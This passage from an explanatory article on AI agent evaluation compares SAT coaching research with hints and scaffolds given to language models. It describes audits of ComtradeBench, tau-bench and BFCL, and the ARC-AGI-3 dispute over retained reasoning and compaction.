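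*The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent synthesis and is not limited to the SAT. It combined 28 experimental and quasi-experimental studies from several countries, many of them on English-language tests. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). For college admission tests alone, it was 0.14, which is close to the SAT figures above and not statistically distinguishable from zero. For other tests, it was 0.41, but the difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

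### Hours of coaching and types of question

Messick and Jungeblut (1980), in *Time and Method in Coaching for the SAT*, found that longer courses tended to produce larger gains. They ranked courses by hours of teaching and by effect, and the two rankings correlated at above 0.7 for both sections. The returns diminished quickly, because each equal increase in score required multiplying the hours. For example, if going from 10 hours to 20 added five points, the next five would take another 20 hours and the five after that another 40. On their estimates, raising both sections by much more than 20 to 30 points would take nearly as much time as full-time schooling. They also noted that longer courses tended to teach more content and skills, so some of the apparent effect of hours may come from what was taught.

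Newer evidence weakens even this pattern. When Briggs removed studies without control groups and added later ones, the correlations fell to 0.31 for verbal and 0.41 for mathematics. Neither was statistically significant. In Becker's data, course length explained 37% of the variation in effects among non-randomised studies and less than 1% among randomised ones, though almost none of the randomised courses lasted longer than 30 hours. In Alderman and Powers's randomised study of eight schools, the largest verbal effect, 28 points, came from the shortest course, which took five hours.

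The type of question has a clearer influence. Evans and Pike randomly assigned students at 12 high schools to instruction in one of three mathematics question formats, or to no instruction. Regular questions pose an ordinary problem. Data sufficiency questions ask only whether the facts provided are enough to solve a problem, and quantitative comparison questions ask which of two quantities is larger. Instruction helped more with the two complicated formats than with regular questions. It helped most with quantitative comparisons, which the Educational Testing Service was then introducing to replace data sufficiency questions. A plausible explanation is that students have to learn how an unusual format works, which has little to do with mathematics and which a coach can teach quickly.

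Narrow verbal formats also seem to be coachable. Holmes and Keffer had students spend eight hours with a computer program that taught Latin and Greek word roots to help them work out antonyms and analogies, which raised SAT verbal scores by about 40 points. The study was small and covered only one rural school. The SAT later dropped antonyms, which probably made this training less useful. In studies of commercial courses, coaching has generally helped more with mathematics than with verbal reasoning, perhaps because mathematics is closer to what schools teach, but Briggs points to several courses with the opposite result.

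The content of a course also matters. Hao and colleagues found an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations for courses on the subject matter of the test and 0.32 for drilling on its content and format, but −0.04 for teaching broad knowledge or skills. Preparation that included test-taking skills had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for preparation that didn't. These comparisons are between different studies, so other features of the courses could explain part of the differences. Still, they suggest that an evaluator can learn more about a piece of advice by reading it than by measuring its length.

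### What a coached score means

A coaching effect of 20 points could mean that students reason better or that they have learned how the test works. Messick separated three ways in which coaching can raise a score, and only the last threatens the score's validity:

| What the coaching does | What happens to the meaning of the score | A rough counterpart for the timesheet agent |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the ability itself | The higher score is accurate, because the student can do more | Further training that makes the model better at finding faults |
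| Removes an obstacle such as unfamiliarity or anxiety | The score becomes more accurate, although the ability has not changed | A clear description of how the editing tool works |
| Teaches tricks that work on the test | The score overstates the ability | A tip that faulty lines in this benchmark always occur twice |

Removing an obstacle reduces construct-irrelevant variance, as access support does for a model. But if only some students practise with an unfamiliar answer sheet, for example, comparisons between students are still unfair because the others' scores remain too low. Testing organisations can fix this by giving everybody the same practice material. Evaluators can fix it even more easily by giving every model the same access support.

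Tricks are harder to identify. Briggs cites Nancy Cole's alternative view that a well-made test should not reward general test-taking tricks at all, and that the greater danger is teaching material specific to the test but unrelated to the ability being tested. The Latin roots are hard to categorize. Knowing them enlarges a student's vocabulary, but if a student learns only the roots that help with antonyms, the score overstates the improvement.

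The obvious way to test whether coaching improves ability as well as scores is to see whether coached students also do better elsewhere. Briggs knew of no SAT coaching study designed to answer this, although Marron's had some relevant data. The coached students did worse after entering a military academy than their SAT scores would have predicted, as expected if coaching had raised their scores more than their abilities. Hao and colleagues found only four studies that measured whether preparing for one test helped on another in a similar area. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations and not statistically significant. These studies give little reason to assume that the benefits of coaching transfer, though four studies are too few to rule it out.

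### How far the comparison with AI holds

A coached student has to understand the advice, remember it for weeks and notice during the exam when it applies. A model that gets a hint has the advice in its prompt while it works, like a candidate who may bring notes, and only has to read and use it. A gain from the hint is therefore weaker evidence of ability than the same gain from a course. The checklist from the timesheet task doesn't fit any of Messick's three categories very well, because it supplies part of the plan during the test.

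For the same reason, we can't infer much from the SAT figures about how much a hint will add. SAT coaches did not have the questions for the next exam, whereas a learning section can contain the answer to the task the model is about to attempt. The closest human equivalent is taking a practice test first. Hao and colleagues cite a 1984 synthesis of 40 such studies, in which practising on the identical test raised scores by 0.42 standard deviations and practising on a different version raised them by 0.23. Those students had to remember what they had seen, but the timesheet lessons stay in the prompt, so they could turn a task a model nearly always fails into one it nearly always passes.

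Training is more like coaching than a hint is. If a developer trains a model on thousands of tasks that resemble a benchmark, what the model learns is stored in its weights and carries over to every later test. Outsiders can't remove it, just as a school can't make a student forget a course. Deleting a hint from the prompt therefore shows how the model performs without that hint, but the model still has any coaching it got in training.

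Hints are much easier to study than coaching because an evaluator can remove them and run the same model, with identical weights, on the same task with and without the hint. The evaluator can then measure $G_0$, which SAT researchers had to guess, and the bias in the equation disappears apart from chance. The evaluator doesn't have to find matched students or model why some of them signed up. In some randomised SAT studies, control students who knew that their test didn't count and that they would be coached later did worse than on their earlier test, which made coaching look more effective. This problem mostly goes away with hints, because a model working without the hint need not have any information about the other condition.

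This advantage exists only if somebody runs both conditions. Anyone comparing published leaderboard entries, some with elaborate advice and some with little, faces the same problem as the FTC's Boston office. Teams that write careful advice may also choose stronger models, allow more steps and spend longer fixing their tools. Some of their lead would then have appeared without the advice, just as Company A's students were already improving faster before they enrolled.

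Dropout can bias even a randomised experiment. In a study of Black students in San Francisco, 23 of the 39 students assigned to immediate coaching remained, compared with 12 of the 29 assigned to later coaching. The estimated effect on verbal scores was 121 points, far above any estimate from the larger controlled studies. An evaluator can make the same mistake by discarding trials that crash or run out of time. If a long hint uses up the budget on hard tasks, removing the unfinished trials leaves the hinted condition with an easier set of tasks.

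The same kind of coaching can help some test-takers much more than others, so evaluators should also be wary of quoting one figure for the effect of a hint. Across Alderman and Powers's eight schools, the effect of coaching ranged from about −3 to 28 points. In the studies that Hao and colleagues combined, students who already had experience of the test or of preparing for it gained 0.69 standard deviations, against 0.06 for those with none. Models may not follow the same pattern as students.

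Measuring transfer is much easier with models than it was with students. Suppose advice about searching for copied lines raises a model's pass rate on the timesheet benchmark from 40% to 70%. The evaluator can then give the same model the same advice on repair tasks from other programs, where faults are not always duplicated. The advice is useful more widely if the gain persists on those tasks, and mostly a trick for the timesheet benchmark if it disappears.

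## Listing what the scaffold supplies and who makes each decision

An evaluator has to find a hint before testing what it adds, and scaffolds supply some strategy in places that few people check, such as error messages and retry code. The evaluator therefore audits the scaffold before the main trials. This means collecting all the information the scaffold gives the model and every action it takes for the model, listing the decisions that the claim is about, marking who makes each one, and then classifying each supplied item by how much of the task it gives away.

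### Collecting the texts and actions

The list should start from the exact text of every call to the model, saved over a few trials, including tool descriptions, skill documents and recorded lessons. The published prompt is a poor starting point because it may contain slots that the scaffold fills during the run. The trials should include some failures and at least one run long enough for the scaffold to compact the history, since failure and compaction can both add text that never appears in a short, successful trial.

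Error messages belong in the collection too. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o 30 times on one task from ComtradeBench, the data-collection benchmark they audited. Each time, the model began by requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. The service rejected the request with the same "retry" flag it attaches to temporary faults. In 16 trials the model kept repeating the request and submitted no records. In the other 14 it tried page 1 and solved the task. An auditor who read only the system prompt would not have known about the flag, which may or may not have caused the failures.

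The saved text doesn't show what the scaffold does without calling the model, so someone also has to read the scaffold's code. Tau-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests by talking to a simulated customer and updating a database, comes with four scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues found that one keeps only the first tool call when a model sends several at once, and ends the trial if a call is badly formatted. Another tolerates the same formatting error.

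A language model can do some of this reading. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to work out who makes each of five decisions in three scaffolds. In three runs, it agreed with the team on 13 or 14 of the 15 answers. These were the team's own reference scaffolds, though, and a large commercial scaffold would probably be harder.

### Marking who makes each decision

The list of decisions should come from the written claim, because a list drawn from the code would include only what a programmer had thought of. For the claim that a model can plan small repairs, the timesheet task involves at least these five:

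| Decision | Bare prompt | Prompt with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to reproduce the error first | Model | Scaffold |
| Where the fault is | Model | Model |
| Whether to look for a second copy | Model | Model, with a nudge from the last step |
| How to test the repair | Model | Mostly scaffold |
| When to stop | Model, within the step limit | Model, after a review that the checklist requires |

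A scaffold can suggest a step in a checklist, which the model can ignore, or enforce it in code. In both cases, the step counts as the scaffold's decision if the claim is that the model thinks of it without help.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the decisions that the claim is about, and $D_{\text{model}}$ those that the scaffold leaves to the model. The score can support a claim about the model only if

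$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}},$$

that is, if the model makes every claimed decision. When the condition fails, the evaluator can either return the missing decisions to the model or change the claim to one about the agent.

Leaving a decision to the model isn't enough if the decision has no effect on the score. Let $A$ be the action the model chooses and $Y$ the resulting score. Zhang and colleagues also require that the choice varies and that it matters:

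$$\mathrm{Var}(A) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad E[Y \mid A = a_1] \neq E[Y \mid A = a_2] \text{ for some } a_1, a_2.$$

However many trials it includes, a benchmark can't measure judgment about retries if every model always retries a failed request or if retrying and skipping lead to the same score. An evaluator can easily check whether the scores differ by running one script that always retries and another that always skips.

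A decision cannot always be assigned entirely to the model or the scaffold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of the CORE-Bench benchmark, ran the same models in different scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 used vision to read material at a rate of 3% in Claude Code and 62% in the CORE-Agent scaffold. The model may well have made the choice in both, but from options that the scaffold had made easier or harder to use. The study concludes that model and scaffold effects are not cleanly separable. Marking a decision as the model's therefore means only that the model chose among the options it had.

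### Five classes of supplied item

The last step of the audit is to sort the collected texts and actions:

| Class | Test question | Example from the timesheet task |
|---|---|---|
| Access support | Could a model that has the ability fail without this, for a reason outside the claim? | A description of how the editing tool treats spaces |
| Fact about the task | Does it state the goal, materials or rules without recommending a method? | "Timesheets use the 24-hour clock" |
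| General working advice | Would the sentence make sense in almost any task? | "Check your work before submitting" |
| Task-specific strategy | Does it recommend a method for this kind of task? | "Search for other copies of any faulty line" |
| Part of the solution | Does it contain something that the model was supposed to find or produce? | "The overtime file has its own copy of the calculation" |

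Many items fit more than one class, so it helps to ask the questions from the bottom of the table up and stop at the first yes. For example, the sentence about the overtime file states a fact about the task, but the model was supposed to discover that fact, so the sentence counts as part of the solution.

Sometimes the class depends on the test data as well as the wording. One of tau-bench's scaffolds shows the model example conversations, which would normally count as task-specific strategy. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that some of these examples overlap with the benchmark's own test set, and excludes the scaffold from its analysis for that reason. The overlapping examples are part of the solution, and an auditor could discover the overlap only by comparing the examples with the test tasks.

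### Access and strategy in educational testing

Schools and exam boards have long decided which students may have extra time, large print or someone to read the questions aloud. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, quote the profession's definition of an accommodation as an adjustment that does not alter the construct the test measures. A modification does alter it, so scores with and without the change no longer mean the same thing. Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, distinguishes the target skills a test is designed to measure from the access skills a student needs to take it, such as seeing the page. Accommodations should make up only for missing access skills. Lovett adds that in practice people often don't know whether a change has kept scores comparable.

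The same support can be an accommodation on one test and a modification on another. The National Academies' *Articulating Validation Arguments* considers reading a text aloud to a student with poor eyesight who is taking the US national reading assessment. This is an accommodation if the assessment covers only comprehension, because it gives the student access to the text, but a modification if the assessment also covers turning printed letters into words, because it does part of the tested work for the student. The assessment's framework didn't specify whether that skill was included, so nobody could say whether the support was appropriate.

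Researchers have looked for a way to settle such cases with scores. They give the support to students who face the obstacle and to students who don't, and compare the gains:

$$B = (Y_{\text{obstacle, with}} - Y_{\text{obstacle, without}}) - (Y_{\text{none, with}} - Y_{\text{none, without}}).$$

$Y$ is the average score in each condition, and $B$ is the differential boost. The strict version of the test requires the support to help the students with the obstacle and do almost nothing for the others. The looser version requires only that $B$ be positive. Large print should pass both versions because it helps people with poor eyesight and hardly anyone else.

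Many supports fail the strict version of the test. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) lists 14 experiments on students with disabilities. Six found the expected pattern, two found it in part and six did not find it. In four of the last six, the students with disabilities gained nothing, and in the other two both groups gained. The list comes from a review by Sireci, Li and Scarpati, *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, which found that extra time fairly consistently helped students with disabilities more than others. Sireci, Li and Scarpati therefore proposed revising the test.

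The looser version fits the average results better. *A Meta-Analysis of Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Vanchu-Orosco, 2012) combined 34 studies and found average gains of 0.30 standard deviations for students with disabilities and 0.17 for other students. Vanchu-Orosco takes this as support for differential boost, but the other students, who were assumed not to need help, still gained more than half as much. NCEO's *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of K–12 Test Accommodations* found 13 studies from 2024, most of them about how schools implement accommodations, so newer research may not settle the matter soon.

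A support can also pass the test and still change what an exam measures. The National Research Council imagines a spelling exam on which students may ask for a dictionary. If only those still learning English improve, the dictionary passes, though the exam no longer measures spelling. Reading an exam aloud raises a similar worry. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation* (Buzick and Stone, 2014) found that it raised reading scores for students with and without disabilities, but more for those with disabilities. According to a summary of the results, students with disabilities gained 0.56 standard deviations in reading, where the support was more likely to do part of the task being tested, and only 0.13 in mathematics.

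Sometimes $B$ is positive for the wrong reason. In one study of simplified English, the gap between native speakers and learners narrowed mainly because the native speakers did worse on the simplified test.

Evidence from outside the test is more informative. In the 1980s, some students with learning disabilities had up to 12 hours for the SAT instead of about three. The National Research Council reports that their later college grades were lower than their scores predicted, and the gap grew with the amount of extra time. Some extra time may well have been appropriate, but these students seem to have had too much.

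For models, the main weakness of differential boost is that a positive $B$ shows that an item helps models that lack something, but not whether they lack an access skill or the ability being tested. In an invented example, a better editing tool raises one model from 30% to 55% and another, which never had trouble with the old tool, from 60% to 61%. The differential boost is 24 points. The checklist could produce the same four numbers if the first model planned badly and the second planned well.

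Dembitzer and Kettler (2018), in *Testing Adaptations*, therefore recommend identifying the access skills and defining the construct before looking for a boost. Evaluators can test many access skills directly. For the editing tool, they could dictate ten exact changes, so that there is no fault to find, and see whether each model can make them. If the better tool helps every model, Lovett's advice for exams also applies. Evaluators would check again whether the tool affects a target skill and, if it does not, consider giving it to every model.

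### The ComtradeBench audit

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had helped build ComtradeBench, finalized its scaffold, scorer and leaderboard before they suspected a problem. The benchmark was supposed to test a model's choices about retrying requests, fetching pages, removing duplicates and summary rows, and submitting the cleaned records, but the original scaffold's code made all of these decisions. That is why a script with no language model nearly matched two frontier models, Kimi and Claude (96.8 against 97.5). On one task, two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, received identical scores in every run.

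The team then compared three levels of scaffolding:

| Level | What the scaffold does | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries, fetches all pages, cleans the records and submits them | Fills in a template | The models tie |
| L1 | Fetches pages and writes the final file | Chooses whether to retry or skip after a fault | No model skips in 120 trials |
| L2 | Passes tool calls and results back and forth | Makes every decision and writes out the cleaned records | The models differ widely |

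L1 isolates one decision and removes the clerical work, but it failed the requirement that choices vary because no model ever chose to skip.

The scorer was a separate problem, because it checked only the form of the submission and the agent's own report. In a direct test, invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct records, and an empty file with a well-formed report scored 0.648. The new scorer uses a standard measure called $F_1$:

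$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of submitted records that are correct and $R$ is the share of true records that the agent submitted. Missing records and invented ones both lower the score.

To separate the two faults, the team ran seven models on a task with duplicate records, five times in each scaffold, and graded every trial with both scorers:

| | Original scorer | New scorer |
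|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold (L0) | All seven models at 0.987 | All seven models at 1.000 |
| Decisions left to the model (L2) | From 0.000 to 0.948 | From 0.000 to 1.000 |

Changing only the scorer did not separate the seven models, because they had all submitted identical files. Changing only the scaffold, so that the models made the decisions, produced real differences between them, but the original scorer measured those differences badly. It gave 0.523 to Llama's submissions, which contained no correct records, and 0.768 to GPT-5's, which were perfect. The new scorer was needed to measure the differences correctly.

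After both repairs, the team ran eight models on five tasks, ten times each. Average scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama and Qwen. GPT-5 scored 0.930, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.924, and GPT-4o scored 0.805. The benchmark now distinguished good models from poor ones, whereas before the repairs a script had nearly matched the best models.

Llama's zero at L2 is weak evidence about its judgment, however, because it reflects a failure to write out the records. Llama submitted nothing at L2, but at L1 it had fetched about 83% of the records, roughly the most the setup allowed. A sixth task has 750 records at about 54 tokens each, or some 40,000 tokens. The models could write at most 6,000 or 12,000, so none could have done well, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.043. The team left this task out of the main results.

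L2 therefore returned the decisions to the model but also removed some access support. Unless the claim covers copying out long lists, a tool that saves the records the model has selected would be better. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar design for future versions, in which the model submits only the identifiers of the records it selects.

### The audits of tau-bench and BFCL

Tau-bench's scorer held up much better. It checks the final state of the database, and it rejected both a corrupted entry and a wrong answer that had the right form. (Five of the 115 retail tasks do pass if the agent does nothing at all.) The scaffolds made more difference. Zhang and colleagues ran three models on the same 15 retail tasks in each of the four scaffolds and found these average scores:

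| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling: uses the model's built-in format for function calls | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot: adds example conversations | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act: the model writes each action as text | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct: the model also writes its reasoning before each action | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score fell by 0.267, or four tasks out of 15, from the tool-calling scaffold to the ReAct scaffold. It tied with Sonnet in one scaffold and came last in another. When the team repeated one of Sonnet's runs with nothing changed, the score moved by 0.133, and none of the differences they tested between scaffolds was statistically significant. ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, so a real effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The scaffolds also differ in how they handle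 badly formatted calls, so these figures don't isolate the effect of advice.

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can write a correct call to a piece of software. Zhang and colleagues tested one of its scorers on five prepared answers to each of 400 tasks, and it accepted every correct call and rejected every faulty one. The scorer compares calls with a specification without running them, and the team did not audit the scaffold. They conclude that a BFCL score supports a claim about writing valid calls, while a tau-bench score supports a claim about a particular model in a particular scaffold.

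### Borderline items

The instruction "Check your work before submitting" is general working advice by the test in the table, and many evaluators would consider it harmless. It probably is harmless if the claim is about knowledge of Python. But if the claim is about planning or reliability, deciding to check is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, and a model that checks only when told to has received help. If the evaluator includes the instruction because any sensible user would, the claim should be about how the model performs with ordinary instructions, and the evaluator should write down which instructions count as ordinary.

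Small changes in wording can move this sentence into any of several classes:

- "You can submit only once" is a fact about the task, although it may prompt a careful model to check.
- "Test a night shift before you submit" is task-specific strategy because it picks the test.
- "Check the overtime file before you submit" gives away part of the solution.
- Code that blocks the first submission until the model has reviewed its changes takes the decision away altogether.

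Tools need the same attention to wording. An empty to-do list is access support, but an instruction in its description to write a plan before every task is advice. A counter showing ten steps remaining provides a fact, while the added words "start finishing now" would be advice on how to use them. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning available, one of the settings in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute, gives the model no advice and usually counts as access support, unless the claim is about working with limited memory.

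Some items have no obvious purpose. Many system prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert programmer, which neither removes an obstacle nor recommends a method. Lovett describes a loosely similar category in exams, comfort measures that make a test more pleasant but aren't necessary for access. The simplest choice is to delete such a sentence, or to keep it for every model if deleting it would break comparisons with earlier results.

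Two people should classify the items separately, since the person who wrote the scaffold is likely to see its advice as common sense. If they still disagree after rereading the claim, they should list the item under the class that gives the model more help. They should not delete it automatically, because removing too much can make a test measure clerical work, as the ComtradeBench zeros show. It is worth running trials both with and without a disputed item.

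## Choosing the conditions under which models are tested

After auditing a scaffold, the evaluator has to choose which scaffold to run the models in. The usual options are one minimal scaffold for every model, each provider's own scaffold, the best of several scaffolds, and the scaffold that somebody plans to deploy. Each option suits a different question, so the evaluator should base the choice on the written claim.

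### What speaks for each condition

A shared minimal scaffold gives every model the same tools and the same few sentences of instruction. It suits comparisons between models because none gets better advice than the others, and outsiders can easily read the scaffold and rerun the test. But it can still favour some models, because one provider's models may depend on a feature the scaffold lacks.

Testing a model in its provider's own scaffold, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, shows what that provider's customers can expect, but does not necessarily get the most out of the model. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents on long tasks, compares time horizons, meaning roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in Claude Code as in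 ReAct, a very simple loop of acting and looking at the result. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of bootstrap samples (recalculations from randomly redrawn results). GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's own scaffold, Triframe, in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as they go, whereas its tests ran without any human input. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. Anyone testing a scaffold they plan to deploy should therefore match the human supervision it will have in use. Otherwise, the test may understate how well an agent will do when programmers supervise it, or overstate how well it will do when left to run alone overnight.

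Taking the best of several scaffolds comes closest to showing the most that a model can do, but the highest of several scores is partly luck. Suppose that five scaffolds all have a true pass rate $p$ of 50% on a benchmark of $n = 100$ tasks. Each score then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If the errors are independent, the best of the five scores will be about 1.16 standard errors too high on average, so the evaluator would report nearly 56%. Choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring it on another removes this bias.

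### The reasons for ARC-AGI-3's minimal scaffold

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by pressing a few keys or clicking on cells, and then complete a series of levels. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists four abilities that the benchmark tests: exploration, building a model of how the game works, setting goals, and planning and carrying out a series of actions.

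The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a good human player completes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the level earns

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that completes a level in twice as many actions as the human earns 25% for it, and an uncompleted level earns nothing. A higher score can therefore come from completing more levels, using fewer actions, or both.

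*ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for keeping human-written strategy off the official leaderboard. First, people who know the 25 public games can build the solutions into a scaffold. The foundation demonstrated this by releasing a scaffold that replays human moves and scores 100% on all 25. The foundation takes official scores only from hidden games. Second, a scaffold with general strategies for this kind of game can raise the score without making the model better at anything else, so the score partly measures the intelligence of whoever designed the scaffold. The human testers received no briefing on strategy, and the foundation wanted the same for models.

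The foundation also gathered evidence by hiring researchers to build scaffolds around three public games and then trying the scaffolds on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the scaffold. The paper concludes that such gains don't carry over to unseen games. However, TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had built for, so in this example the gains carried over unevenly rather than not at all.

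The TR87 result does not support the paper's further conclusion that the format in which models receive the games wasn't what limited them. A model could overcome the format with help from the Duke scaffold, but the format might still have made the games harder.

The official leaderboard gave every model the same five-sentence prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The paper describes this as testing without a harness, although the prompt, the record of past turns and the loop still form a scaffold. At release, scores ranged from 0.10% for Grok-4.20 to 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6.

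### Two settings that tripled a score

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had already examined 160 replays of earlier models' attempts alongside their reasoning. That analysis prompted OpenAI to examine Sol's attempts and the information the model received on each turn. The scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest turns once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol had recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

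OpenAI then ran Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it uses in its own products. Compaction replaces old turns with a summary instead of dropping them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of the previous amount. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later also found a large gain with a newer OpenAI model.

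The new figure immediately led to a poor comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set Sol's 38.3% against the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored in the official test, although the two scores came from different scaffolds and different games. It isn't clear which games are harder. The foundation's 2026 paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes them as harder than the hidden set it uses for the leaderboard. Sol scored higher on the public games.

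According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded that scaffolds custom-made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed. He accepted general settings that a provider offers to all its customers, even if they differ between providers, as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games in its standard scaffold and in a "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. It ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort. The adapter was cheaper at every level, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 per run against $26,000 to $50,000, and it scored much higher:

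| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the adapter, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences. It mattered a lot with the standard scaffold, but Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the standard scaffold keeps. That would fit OpenAI's diagnosis, but ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so chance may explain some of the difference.

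ARC Prize now reports the two conditions separately and labels each result, but the labels are easily dropped when the scores are repeated. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score, which is reasonable for a claim about a product. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. With the standard scaffold for both models, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

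By November, the highest scores were too close to the maximum to separate the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter. The list gives one score per model, so anyone comparing the scores should first check that they come from the same kind of scaffold.

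### Access support or part of the test

OpenAI's settings contain no advice about the games, so Astra's gain from them isn't a coaching effect. The dispute is about whether keeping track of one's own earlier thinking is part of what the benchmark is meant to measure.

There is a good case against the standard scaffold's practice of discarding a model's reasoning after every turn. Memory is not among the four abilities that the foundation set out to test. The people who provided the human baseline could remember why they had made their last move, and a person who forgot this after every turn would probably play badly too. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard scaffold tests them under conditions they weren't trained for.

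ARC Prize argues that the standard scaffold provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. Deciding which observations matter is arguably part of building a model of the game. The standard scaffold is also the same for every provider. With the adapter, outsiders can't read the retained reasoning, so an auditor can't check everything the model receives. Nothing suggests that the hidden text contains strategy from anyone other than the model, but evaluators can't verify this.

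*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) provides some evidence on what a capable model can make up for. In an artificial task, a small OpenAI model saw a fact early on and needed it later to choose among ten options, but by then the scaffold had dropped it. When the model could look the fact up again, it did so and succeeded in all 200 episodes. When it couldn't, it succeeded in 15, roughly what guessing would give. A small Anthropic model succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up and in none when it couldn't. Reasoning ability cannot recover a fact that is gone for good, and a player of ARC-AGI-3 needs many facts from earlier in the game, such as a rule worked out twenty moves ago.

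Lencevicius also broke down the gap between ARC Prize's two scaffolds, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games:

| Scaffold | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Standard: drops old turns, invites the model to take notes | 9.2 |
| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 63.1 |
| Summarises old turns, no invitation | 36.3 |
| Provider adapter: summarises old turns, keeps the model's reasoning, no invitation | 71.8 |

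These numbers are shaky because each score comes from one run per game, Lencevicius picked games with a large known gap, and two runs of the same game in the standard scaffold scored 58 and 18. Still, the results suggest that summaries the model writes itself can close much of the gap without retained reasoning.

The supposedly minimal scaffold, unlike the adapter, includes a sentence telling the model to put anything it should carry forward into its reply. This is advice on method, because it reminds a model that has to manage its own notes to do so. In this experiment, the score fell 27 points when the sentence was removed, though other things varied too.

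On balance, the two settings look like access support if the claim is that a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and the adapter score is the better evidence for that claim. If the claim is that a model can also manage its own memory through plain text, the settings do part of the tested task. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage its memory this way, which is a reasonable standard but requires more than the four abilities in the foundation's paper.

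Chollet's rule concerns whether someone built the scaffold for the benchmark, so it doesn't settle cases where a general-purpose feature, such as code execution, does the work that the benchmark tests. In another scaffold, PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own programs, and it wrote search algorithms and a maze solver. Astra deserves credit for writing them, but ordinary software then carried out the search. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and its policy is to leave tools off unless the published configuration includes them.

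### When a bare scaffold hides ability

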